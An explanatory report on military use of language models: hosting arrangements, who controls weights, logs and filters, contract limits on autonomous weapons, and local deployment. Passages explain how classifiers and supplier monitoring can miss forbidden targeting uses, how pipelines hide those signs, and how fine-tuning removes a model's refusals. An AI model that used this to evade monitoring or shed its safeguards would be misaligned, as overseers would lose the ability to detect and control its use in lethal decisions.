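The integrator also changes who has a contract with whom. The platform companies agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, while the Pentagon dealt with them as its contractors. DISA makes the main contractor responsible for the security of every service that its own is built on, but that duty covers data protection, not how officers use the model.

A supplier that cannot see prompts has few ways to learn how the military uses its model except by asking its partners. One of the Pentagon's arguments for blacklisting Anthropic was that an executive at the company had asked a military software vendor about an operation. The court found nothing in the record to show whether the question concerned the model's competence, the morality of the operation or something else.

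In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) propose that a state should own the layer between the model and its users. The state would choose which model handles each task, decide when to change versions, set the limits and keep the logs, so that it could replace one supplier's model with another's. The proposal is conceptual and they have not tested it, but it identifies a weakness in the American arrangement. If Palantir owns that layer, the Pentagon can replace Claude and still depend on Palantir for the routing, the logs and the user interface.

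Wei and Shu treat the supplier's limits on use as a threat to the state's authority, while Anthropic regards the same limits as a safeguard. Moving these limits into a state-owned layer lets the state remove them.

### Behind an air gap

In November 2025 Google announced that NATO's communications agency had bought the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, a set of racks and software, for the alliance's joint training and analysis centre in Poland. Britain's Ministry of Defence had signed a £400 million contract for the same product two months earlier. Google offers its Gemini models on these systems, but these contracts do not prove that either customer uses a language model for any particular task.

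An air gap stops Google from reading prompts or changing filters remotely. New models and security fixes have to arrive through a controlled transfer, and the operator decides when to install them. Google allows customers to run these installations themselves or to hire Google or another company to do so. The choice matters because a cleared contractor working on site may see everything that a remote engineer cannot.

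Terms such as "on-premises" do not reliably indicate who is in charge. DISA counts a shipping container full of a commercial company's servers as on-premises if it is inside a military perimeter. It can also treat a locked cage in a commercial data centre as "virtually on-premises" if the equipment, network and access meet its conditions. In both cases, the company may own and operate the machines.

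### Open weights on a military's own servers

Chinese military buyers have a simpler option, because the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its weights and they can run them without asking the company. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen tenders from People's Liberation Army bodies that year had mentioned DeepSeek, while only one had mentioned Alibaba's model, Qwen. A tender is a request to buy, so it shows what an office wanted but not whether the system was delivered or worked.

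An open-weight model can be adapted for military use outside its supplier's country. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a military chatbot. Meta's terms prohibited military use at the time, but the researchers already had the weights.

France wants similar independence while keeping a supplier involved. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces says it signed a memorandum with the Paris company Mistral in March 2025. A framework agreement followed in December. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) quotes a statement in which Mistral promised to install its products on France's own infrastructure. The ministry's defence AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the work. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across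 Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* adds that the agreement lasts three years and that France already has a classified AI supercomputer called Asgard.

Mistral publishes the weights of some models and sells others under licence. If France runs a published model, it could keep using it without the company. With a licensed model, France would control the machines but could still need Mistral to renew the licence and provide new versions. Public accounts of the agreement leave unclear which models the forces will use.

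The Pentagon is also interested in open models. Emil Michael told CNBC in May that the classified deals included open-source suppliers, which he called a new effort for the department. Reflection, one of the eight companies, is a start-up that DW describes as making powerful open-source AI.

### How much memory a model needs

How far a model can travel from a data centre depends largely on memory. The weights, also called parameters, normally have to fit in the fast memory of the processor that runs them. The calculation is short:

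memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Engineers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. A model with 70 billion weights then needs 70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 gigabytes (GB). They can also round the weights to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs 35 GB but is usually somewhat less accurate.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
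|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB: one 24 GB graphics card | 4 GB: a good laptop or a small embedded computer |
| 70 billion | 140 GB: two 80 GB data-centre processors | 35 GB: one 48 GB workstation card |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek's R1) | 1,342 GB: several large servers | about 336 GB: one server with eight 80 GB processors |

DeepSeek's R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token it produces. That makes it faster, but it doesn't reduce the memory required by much, because the next token may need different parameters.

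Besides its weights, a model keeps numbers in memory for every token in the conversation, so that it need not reprocess the whole text each time it adds a word. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers, and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token at two bytes each. That comes to 80 × 2,048 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte, per token. A file of 32,000 tokens, roughly 24,000 words, therefore needs about 10.5 GB of memory in addition to the weights.

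The 48 GB card could just serve one analyst with a file that long, since the weights take 35 GB and the file 10.5 GB, or 45.5 GB in total. Ten analysts working at once would need 105 GB for their files alone, three times as much as the 4-bit weights. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4.2 GB for the same file, so a device with 8 GB of memory could hold the model's weights but not the file as well. A field unit short of memory has to accept a smaller model, coarser weights, shorter documents or fewer users.

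### Field servers and devices

A field server can be an ordinary server in a vehicle or a shelter. DISA's guide already provides for government-owned clouds at the "tactical edge", which the military can authorise like its other systems. With one or two large processors, a field server could run a 70-billion-parameter model for a small staff. A laptop or a drone's computer has to use a much smaller model.

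The American start-up EdgeRunner AI has built a military assistant that works offline on a laptop. It is based on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that runs in 16 GB of memory. In France, Mistral's *Advancing defense research with cutting-edge AI technology* (2026) lists robotics and embedded systems (computers built into other machines) among the subjects of its research with AMIAD. This suggests interest but doesn't show that French forces have a language model on a vehicle.

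Reuters reported that the Chinese state arms maker Norinco had presented a vehicle "powered by DeepSeek" that could drive itself on combat-support tasks. It is unclear from that phrase whether the language model ran on board or was accessed over a radio link, or whether it had any part in the driving.

### Who controls what

The table below shows who usually controls what. The entries for classified clouds are based on the court's findings about Claude and on the reported terms for OpenAI and Google. The entries for air-gapped centres, military servers and devices mostly follow from who physically holds the machines, and a contract can change those arrangements.

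| | Supplier's government cloud | Supplier's model in a classified cloud | Air-gapped data centre | Military's own servers, open weights | Field server or device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | Supplier or its cloud partner | Cloud company or contractor holds a copy | The centre's operator holds a copy | The military | Whoever has the machine, including a captor |
| Who sees prompts and outputs? | The military; supplier's staff if the contract allows | The military and some cleared contractors; not Anthropic | The military and the operator | The military | The user and anyone who later retrieves the data |
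| Who sets the filters? | Supplier, within the contract | OpenAI sets its own; Google adjusts on request; Anthropic has only the model's training | Operator or military, on top of the model's training | The military | Whoever prepared the machine |
| Who installs updates? | Supplier | Cloud company or contractor, after military approval | Operator, by controlled transfer | The military | The unit or its support staff, when they can reach it |
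| Who can cut access? | Supplier, cloud company or military | Military, cloud company or integrator; a supplier may end its contract | Operator or military; supplier can withhold new versions | The military | Whoever has the machine; others only if it has a link |
| Who keeps the logs? | Provider and military, as the contract divides them | Cloud company, integrator and military, inside the network | Operator and military | The military, if it chooses to record | The machine, until someone collects or erases them |

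A supplier's influence generally falls from left to right, but there are exceptions. OpenAI's deal gives it more say inside a classified cloud than Anthropic had, and a supplier hired to operate an air-gapped centre could see more than either company.

The military gains most of the control that the supplier loses, and it also becomes responsible for keeping records. If the model runs on the military's own servers, nobody outside the chain of command would notice if logging were switched off. MeriTalk describes one attempt at a rule, a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026. It requires AI services used to write the department's own software to let designated officials audit their use, and it directs development teams to record which models and versions they used. The instruction covers software development, but a targeting staff could need the same records far more.

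Congress may add a broader requirement. A House subcommittee's draft from May 2026, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would have the Pentagon's AI office set up a single process for approving, deploying and governing models on its main AI platforms. The draft emphasizes speed, and faster approval would leave testers less time with each new version.

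### Training on classified data

An armed force can give a model secret information by having software paste documents into the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. It can also fine-tune the model, changing its weights by training it further on the force's own documents. Mistral has said it will fine-tune models on French defence data. The Pentagon's planned regional translation centres would probably have to train on classified material too.

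Existing American rules restrict suppliers from training models on Pentagon data but do not forbid it entirely. DISA bars cloud providers from using the data for anything the contract does not specify. The September instruction on software development requires a guarantee that suppliers will not use government data or prompts to train public models or any other models outside the department. If its contract allowed it, a supplier could still train a separate copy of its model that never leaves the department's network.

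Training a model takes far more computing power than using it to answer questions. A standard training method needs about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, because it stores corrections and running averages alongside the weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is about 1,120 GB, eight times what the model needs to run at 16 bits. France has Asgard for training. The House draft would require a plan to modernise the Pentagon's top secret networks, including their AI computing equipment.

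Engineers can save most of that memory by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. This also helps with security, because the secret material affects only the add-on. The add-on can stay on the classified network while the base model remains an ordinary commercial file.

Weights trained on secret files have to be handled as secret. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that they could get GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word. Search software can check a user's clearance before it fetches a document, but once a document has shaped the weights, a clearance check can't reliably separate its contents from the rest. A force that trains one model on files from several secret programmes would have to restrict it to people cleared for all of them, or train a separate add-on for each group.

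Classified training also makes it harder to change models. Supplier staff without clearance could no longer examine the military's version to find out why it had failed. An add-on works only with the model it was made for, so the military would have to repeat the training and tests for every new base model or keep the old one.

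## Does cloud-only hosting keep a language model out of weapons?

Much of OpenAI's public case about weapons is that its models cannot power a fully autonomous weapon because they stay in a data centre. A language model on another continent would be too slow to steer a drone through its last few seconds of flight, but it could still choose what the drone attacks. Only OpenAI's other safeguards (its filters, staff and contract) could prevent that.

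### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their deal on 27 February 2026, and the company published its account the next day. OpenAI lists three "red lines": nobody may use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scores. Its models are to run only in the cloud, not on edge devices. OpenAI runs its own safety stack, including classifiers meant to verify that nobody crosses the red lines. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", though OpenAI does not describe them approving individual uses, so the phrase is looser here than in discussions of weapons. The contract also sets legal limits, and OpenAI says it could end the deal if the government broke them.

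After public criticism, the two sides added wording on 2 March but left the weapons clause unchanged. The new wording bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement.

Outsiders can read that clause, but not the term that keeps OpenAI's models in the cloud, which the company has only described. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, OpenAI sent links to earlier public statements by its chief executive, Sam Altman. A freedom-of-information lawsuit brought out more in September. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a contract document dated 27 February that lets OpenAI place engineers with combatant commands and other units close to operations. The government blacked out all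 of the document's "System Oversight" section, which may contain the powers OpenAI describes or weaker ones.

### The argument and its premises

OpenAI's reasoning about weapons is short:

1. A fully autonomous weapon needs its model at the edge.
2. The agreement allows OpenAI's models only in the cloud.
3. Therefore OpenAI's models cannot power a fully autonomous weapon.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Transformer supports the first premise with the usual argument that a weapon has to make decisions in real time and an enemy can cut its connection to a data centre.

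The second premise depends on what counts as the cloud. The Pentagon's security rules provide for clouds at the "tactical edge", and a shipping container of a cloud company's servers can sit inside a military perimeter. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* notes that the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a Pentagon cloud programme, is working to move computing closer to the fighting. A container at a forward airfield could be officially classed as a cloud even though it operates at the edge. OpenAI rules out "edge devices" but has not published a definition, and if the term covers only the drone, the container is allowed.

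### How fast could a distant model answer?

The first premise is partly a claim about time, so a rough calculation helps. Suppose a drone sends a picture to a distant model, since many current models accept images as well as text, and waits for an instruction:

delay = signal time there and back + upload + reading the prompt + (tokens in the reply ÷ tokens per second)

Even over a slow connection, through a satellite in geostationary orbit 35,786 km up, a language model could return a short command in about 2.2 seconds. The question and the answer each travel up and down once, about 143,000 km in total, which takes 0.48 seconds at the speed of light. Sending a 100-kilobyte picture at one megabit per second takes 0.8 seconds. If the model needs half a second to read the prompt and then writes 50 tokens a second, a 20-token command takes 0.9 seconds. If the model first writes 500 tokens of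 reasoning, as many models do on harder problems, the total rises to about 12.2 seconds.

| Target | Distance it moves in 2.2 seconds | Distance it moves in 12.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Parked missile launcher | 0 | 0 |
| Car at 54 km/h | 33 m | 183 m |
| Incoming missile at 300 m per second | 660 m | About 3.7 km |

These delays are too long for a language model to shoot down missiles or steer a drone into a moving car, but it could still choose a parked launcher as a target. A drone that circles for 20 minutes would have time for almost a hundred of the slower answers.

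The satellite link accounts for only half a second of the 12.2-second delay. Most of the delay comes from the model generating text, and a small computer on the drone would probably do that more slowly than a data centre. Putting the model on the weapon may therefore save no time when a decision needs some reasoning.

A program other than the language model can handle the part of an attack that requires speed. According to Transformer, drones of the kind used in Ukraine often carry a small image-recognition model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. This model makes split-second judgements about what the camera sees, while everything else happens in the cloud. A weapon built this way could select and attack a target without human involvement while its language model ran thousands of kilometres away. The first premise is therefore true of some of the weapon's software, but not necessarily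 of its language model.

### What jamming prevents

Jamming is a better argument for OpenAI's position than delay is. In Schneider's interview, Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon adviser, says Russian jamming constantly cut Ukrainian pilots off from their attack drones. Some units were working on using kilometres of fibre-optic cable to keep the connection. Others have weapons with "last-mile autonomy", which can continue alone if the link fails in the final kilometre, using an algorithm that may have a library of permitted targets. A weapon that needed a data centre at that point would fail, so an army facing a competent jammer has good reason not to rely on such a weapon.

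But if a cloud model selects the target before jamming cuts the drone's link, software on board can still finish the attack. The jamming also stops anyone from calling the drone back. Against an enemy that cannot jam, the data centre could stay in contact throughout.

Transformer describes an AI-powered drone in Ukraine, the Bumblebee, that needs a person to pick the target but can then carry out the rest of the attack alone, including the strike. Software could pick the target instead without any change to the drone, and that software could run anywhere, including in the cloud. None of the critics cites a case of an OpenAI model choosing a drone's target this way.

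### Why Anthropic turned the idea down

Anthropic reportedly considered the same compromise before OpenAI signed. According to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, someone suggested during the talks that the Pentagon could pledge to run Anthropic's models only in data centres and never on a weapon. The models could help prepare an operation by analysing intelligence but would not decide whom to kill. Anthropic was not satisfied, reasoning that the cloud and the edge now differ by degree because networks can link battlefield drones to cloud data centres. Commanders will also want to keep that connection as strong as possible, since it gives drones access to the most capable models.

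The Decoder's summary adds that Anthropic rejected the proposal after a brief review. In the company's view, a model that makes battlefield decisions raises the same ethical problem whether its server is in Virginia or in the war zone.

The Atlantic's account comes from one unnamed person familiar with the negotiations, and Anthropic had an interest in making its rival's compromise look weak. Field's *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* also quotes an unnamed source with knowledge of the Pentagon talks, who argued that most of the decisions leading up to a strike involve powerful algorithms in the cloud. The two sources may be the same person. But the technical reasoning does not depend on who supplied it, and the delay figures above support it.

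Anthropic's public objection was about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's models were not reliable enough to power them. Cloud hosting helps a little with reliability. A data centre can run a larger and probably more accurate model than a drone can, and engineers can correct it sooner, but the model could still mistake a bus for a launcher.

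Claude's record shows how close a cloud model can come to the use of force. Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* links Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to a question about Claude's role in the January raid that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In the later Iran war, U.S. Central Command used Claude for purposes that included "target identification", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Intercept.

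OpenAI's models are now also cleared for classified networks, which the military uses for mission planning and weapons targeting, as The Jerusalem Post notes. OpenAI has promised to keep its models from directing autonomous weapons, but not to keep them out of targeting altogether. If a model drafted a target list and a commander approved it, that would cross none of the company's three red lines.

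### What the contract forbids

The published clause is narrower than the red line, which bars any use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. Under the clause, the model may not "independently direct" them only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren (2026) points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own policy also does not require a person to approve each engagement. The clause might therefore not apply to a weapon that the department has approved to attack without a person confirming the target.

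Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, go through the contract excerpt clause by clause and conclude that it permits all lawful uses and adds no significant limit. They read the sentence about testing autonomous systems as a description of existing policy, not a promise. That reading may go too far, because the sentence includes the word "must" and judges usually try to give every part of a contract some effect. The clause on human control also has a modest use, because it would give OpenAI its own grounds for complaint if a unit ignored a Pentagon rule requiring such control.

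Other readers also criticized the published excerpt. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called much of it "window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until 2025, interprets the word "direct" as leaving room for a model to be part of an autonomous weapon system as long as the model does not make the final decision. The contract narrows the restriction further by adding the word "independently".

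Altman's summary of the principle, "human responsibility for the use of force", is similarly permissive, because a government can assign responsibility after an attack. The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* contrasts it with the human oversight that Anthropic wanted. Someone has to exercise that oversight before or during the attack.

### What can a classifier tell from a prompt?

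If neither hosting nor the contract rules out a dangerous use, the filters have to catch it. But the wording of a prompt may not show whether its use crosses OpenAI's line. For example, three different users could send a model the same request to rank eleven vehicles by urgency and match each one to an available munition. An officer might send it in an exercise with imaginary vehicles. A planner might send it at the start of a day of checks that ends with a commander's decision. Or a program might send it every thirty seconds and pass the answers straight to armed drones, which is the only one of the three uses that crosses the line.

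Field's source said that a classifier could not confirm whether a person had checked an AI system's decision to attack before the strike. Surveillance poses the same problem, because a request to summarise an American's social media posts looks the same whether it is a single inquiry or one of a million.

Some prompts would reveal that the model was being used in a weapon. The standing instructions might tell the model that it is controlling a drone, or the list of tools might include one that releases a weapon. A new prompt a fraction of a second after each answer would suggest that nobody was reading the answers. But software often hides such signs unintentionally. For example, the language model returns a ranked list, and a separate program turns the top entry into an order. OpenAI's classifier would then receive only the list. A record of each human approval from the targeting software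 would add information, but it would show only that somebody had pressed a button.

Rare violations are also hard to catch without raising many false alarms. Suppose a classified network handles 100,000 prompts a day, of which 10 break the rules. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the bad prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones would raise about 1,009 alarms, of which 9 would be real. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take about 50 hours of staff time a day. Reviewers would also need to know what each prompt was for, which may be missing from the text. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more forbidden uses through.

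OpenAI's cleared engineers could supply some of the missing context. An engineer at a combatant command who saw how the targeting software was connected might notice that the model's output went to the drones without human review. The contract papers describe these engineers as helping government staff set up and use the system, which is different from inspecting it, but they might still report what they saw to the safety researchers. Altman told employees that the company does not get to make operational decisions, so an engineer's report could serve as a warning but not as a veto.

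### Layers, fixed laws and the right to leave

OpenAI's best reply is that it does not rely on any one safeguard. A forbidden use would have to get past the hosting limits, the safety stack, the staff and the contract, as well as existing law. If four safeguards each stopped 80 per cent of forbidden uses and failed independently, only one forbidden use in 625 would get through all four.

But their failures could easily be related. Field's source said that if the government determined an action was legal, OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block it. The same determination would satisfy the contract and leave the staff no grounds to object. If it disabled these three of the four safeguards, one forbidden use in five would get through.

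OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so its models must stay within today's standards even if the government later loosens them. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld reply that American courts would read the phrase as the law at the time of use. Their closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar*, a 1996 Supreme Court case about savings banks whose agreements required them to follow all applicable statutes and regulations. They say the court read this requirement to include later laws. They add that lawyers who want a contract to follow the law as of a certain date include a "freezing clause", and OpenAI has published none.

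Several of their other cases fit less well. In 1911 the court let a railway stop honouring lifetime passes because Congress had since banned free travel. That law took away something a contract had promised, whereas critics of OpenAI's deal fear a new policy that permits more. A customer can promise to use a product more narrowly than the law allows, and such a promise would not restrict Congress. But the Pentagon does not seem to have made one. The published weapons wording gives a date only for the 2023 directive, in the sentence about testing, and its reference to rules that require human control is undated. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out that many of the relevant rules are the department's own, so it can change them at any time without Congress.

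Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it would still have to enforce it. Tillipman (2026), a procurement scholar at George Washington University, doubts in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that it could do so in time. Tillipman explains that under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. The Pentagon often buys AI prototypes through a looser type of agreement, called an other transaction, which gives a supplier only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI did not say in February which type of agreement it had, but documents released since then present the deal as a change to its 2025 prototype agreement. Anthropic's matching award was an other transaction, so OpenAI's probably is too.

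The right to terminate has similar limits. OpenAI would first have to learn of the violation, and by then the strike would be over. Terminating would also end every harmless use of the model, so the threat is hard to carry out. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

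Tillipman still thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection on paper, because a filter, unlike a lawsuit, can act before the harm is done. But it is unclear what happens if the filter blocks something that the contract's "all lawful purposes" language permits.

### Who may change the filters?

In January 2026, before the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo ordering officials to write "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. He also told them to use models free of usage-policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this as covering technical filters as well as contract terms. OpenAI had already accepted the principle for unclassified work. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reports that the company spent months considering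 whether its employees would accept deploying ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, where the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" allowed.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract document released through the lawsuit requested a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft and that it rejected the wording, but the record is unclear on whether it was a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this one was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The document still shows what the Pentagon wanted, whether or not OpenAI agreed to it.

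OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. The blogger Zvi disputed this in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, writing that Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. The court later found that Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything and that Anthropic could not see prompts, which favours OpenAI on this point. If OpenAI describes its terms accurately, it has more technical control than Anthropic had, though Anthropic had the firmer written ban.

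Google's reported terms reverse that balance. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* quotes a clause under which the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without appropriate human oversight and control. The clause therefore covers target selection, which cloud hosting does not prevent. But "should not" is weaker than "will not", and Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. It must also help adjust its filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly criticised both concessions, according to Fortune (2026).

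Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review. Two months later the company accepted a broad contract for classified work, so hosting alone does not explain which military work it will accept.

Little is public about the other suppliers' terms beyond the standard of lawful use. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced eight deals on 1 May for "lawful operational use" and did not mention filters. Fortune reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to terms similar to Google's. The terms can't all be similar, because OpenAI and Google reportedly have opposite terms on who controls the filters.

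| Supplier | Known limit on autonomous weapons | Who may change the filters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI, at its "full discretion" | Company's excerpts and redacted contract papers |
| Google | Not to be used for them, or for target selection, without appropriate human oversight | Google must help change them at the government's request | Press reports |
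| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | None published | Unknown; an official mentioned agreed safety mechanisms | Press reports and an official's statement |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia | None published | Unknown | Press reports and the Pentagon's announcement |

The official in the table, Trump administration under-secretary Jeremy Lewin, said that the OpenAI and xAI deals both included mutually agreed safety mechanisms. Altman, however, told staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers released on xAI or Google, which seems to support Altman. But it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so the comparison is incomplete.

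Even OpenAI's published terms may be out of date. The Pentagon listed the company again among the eight deals of 1 May, and in July Warren asked whether OpenAI's contract still had the 28 February wording.

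## What changes when the model runs locally or on a weapon?

OpenAI's promise to keep its models in the cloud does not seem to cover all of them. Ten days before the company signed its Pentagon agreement, the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg report, revealed that at least two successful bids in a contest for drone software included an OpenAI model. The model was open-weight, so the contractors could run their own copies. A hosting clause in a contract for OpenAI's other models can do little to control copies that contractors already have.

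### Why forces want a local copy

A model in a data centre is useful only while the connection to it works. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025) makes this case on behalf of EdgeRunner AI, the start-up that sells the army an offline assistant. It points out that in a war an enemy can destroy both the data centre and the network leading to it. Drones are even more exposed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes the radio link as the critical weakness of most drones, ground robots and unmanned boats. Jamming, a hill or the curvature of the Earth can break it. War on the Rocks applies the same reasoning to the Pacific, where the American military is preparing to fight without reliable communications.

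Running a model on board a drone may not save much time, because the drone's small computer may take longer to produce an answer than a distant data centre would. It is more likely to save time when many drones share a connection. If 20 drones each send a 100-kilobyte picture over the same one-megabit-per-second link, the last picture arrives after 16 seconds, whereas a model on board could start work at once.

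Secrecy matters in peacetime too, because security rules keep classified data off public networks. In August 2026 EdgeRunner and the U.S. Army's AI centre announced EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model for air-gapped machines. They had trained it partly on Army data. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* adds that soldiers can use a local model as much as they like without paying a supplier for each token.

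Running a model locally can also make a military more independent of its supplier. Wei and Shu describe two ways in which a supplier can influence a military without giving it orders. One is "version drift", when an update to the model or its filters changes the model's recommendations. The other is "withdrawal leverage", the bargaining power of being able to cut off a service the military has built its work around. The Pentagon's trouble replacing Claude shows why officials worry about this. A copy that the military has the right to keep and runs on its own machines removes most of both problems.

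### What the military gains

The main technical gain is that the model stays the same until the military changes it, so that testing means something. Suppose testers put a fixed version through 300 realistic scenarios and see no serious error. A model that failed 1 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of such a clean run:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The testers can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate, in scenarios like those, is below 1 per cent. If the supplier then updates the model, the testers can't assume that result holds for the new version.

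Three hundred runs without a serious error are still not very reassuring, because the true error rate could be just under 1 per cent. If 5,000 drones flew one mission each, that rate would mean almost 50 serious errors. Every copy of a fixed version also makes the same mistakes, so an enemy who captures one can study it to find out what fools the rest.

The military also keeps the records. EdgeRunner's software can log and export what users asked and what the model answered, which could let an investigator reconstruct a planning decision without the supplier's help. This works less well on a weapon than on a laptop, because a drone that explodes on its target destroys any log it hasn't already transmitted. A jammed drone can't transmit anything, so the records most likely to be lost are those of attacks that nobody was watching.

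When the model runs locally or on a weapon, the supplier cannot alter or stop it remotely, but people closer to the machine can still alter or stop it, including whoever loads the software before a mission.

### What it gives up

The first loss is outside monitoring. OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff could not monitor a model running on a laptop in a trench. How much this matters depends on how much the company could see before. Anthropic already could not see the prompts sent to Claude Gov, so moving that model to a field server would have barely reduced the company's visibility.

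Faults also take longer to correct. Suppose developers discover that a model confuses ambulances with troop carriers. If it runs in a data centre, they replace it once and every user has the new version. If it runs on 2,000 field devices, somebody has to update each one. If units update a tenth of the devices still running the old version each week, about 860 (43 per cent) will still have the fault after eight weeks. Commanders could order units to stop using the old version in the meantime, if the order reached them.

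The supplier also can no longer withdraw the model. It can end a contract, refuse to provide new versions and complain in public, but the copy keeps working. The military has a similar problem with lost or stolen devices.

### Licences and refusals

Suppliers usually release open weights with a licence, and some licences forbid military use. A supplier can enforce such a ban only if it learns of a breach, which is unlikely when the copy is on a classified network or held by a foreign army. Researchers with ties to the Chinese military adapted Llama even though Meta's terms prohibited military use.

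A lawsuit in the United States might not achieve much either. When the government, or a contractor acting with its consent, infringes a copyright, a federal statute (28 U.S.C. § 1498) generally lets the owner claim money but not obtain an order to stop. Whether copyright protects model weights at all is also unsettled.

OpenAI's spokesperson nevertheless told Bloomberg that if one of its partners won the drone contest, OpenAI would ensure that any use of its tools followed its usage policies. It may be able to do so here because Applied Intuition, which leads one of the bids, is a strategic partner with reasons to stay on good terms. OpenAI would have far less influence over a stranger who had downloaded the same file.

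The model's own refusals may not last either, because whoever holds the weights can retrain the model to remove them. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) found that public models often refused questions that Army veterans considered realistic. They then removed most of the refusals from EdgeRunner's own model. EdgeRunner regards such refusals as failures, because a soldier in danger may need the answer immediately. That complaint is fair when the question comes from a medic or concerns enemy tactics. But once the refusals are gone, the military alone decides what, if anything, replaces them.

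### Does a smaller model make more mistakes?

Engineers can shrink a model by giving it fewer parameters or by rounding each parameter to fewer bits. Either might make the model less reliable, and most of the evidence on military tasks comes from one company that sells small models.

FitzGerald and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open-weight model, on 1.6 million question-and-answer records drawn from military documents and websites. They compared the resulting model, EdgeRunner 20B, with GPT-5, then one of the best cloud models. Both models answered questions whose correct answers came from official sources, and another language model graded their responses. The table gives the results when both models used a medium amount of reasoning.

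| Test | Questions | EdgeRunner 20B's errors compared with GPT-5's | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | 27% fewer | No |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 32% more | No |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | No |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | Yes |

The company calls this parity, which is an overstatement. The small model did slightly better on the largest test, which is impressive. On the cyber test it made 39 per cent more errors, which might be due to chance or to a real gap that 142 questions were too few to confirm. When both models reasoned at length, EdgeRunner 20B made about 70 per cent more errors than GPT-5 on combat medicine, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

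A medic also could not count on the small model to do better by reasoning for longer. Its error rate on the medical questions rose with each increase in reasoning, although the margins of error overlap.

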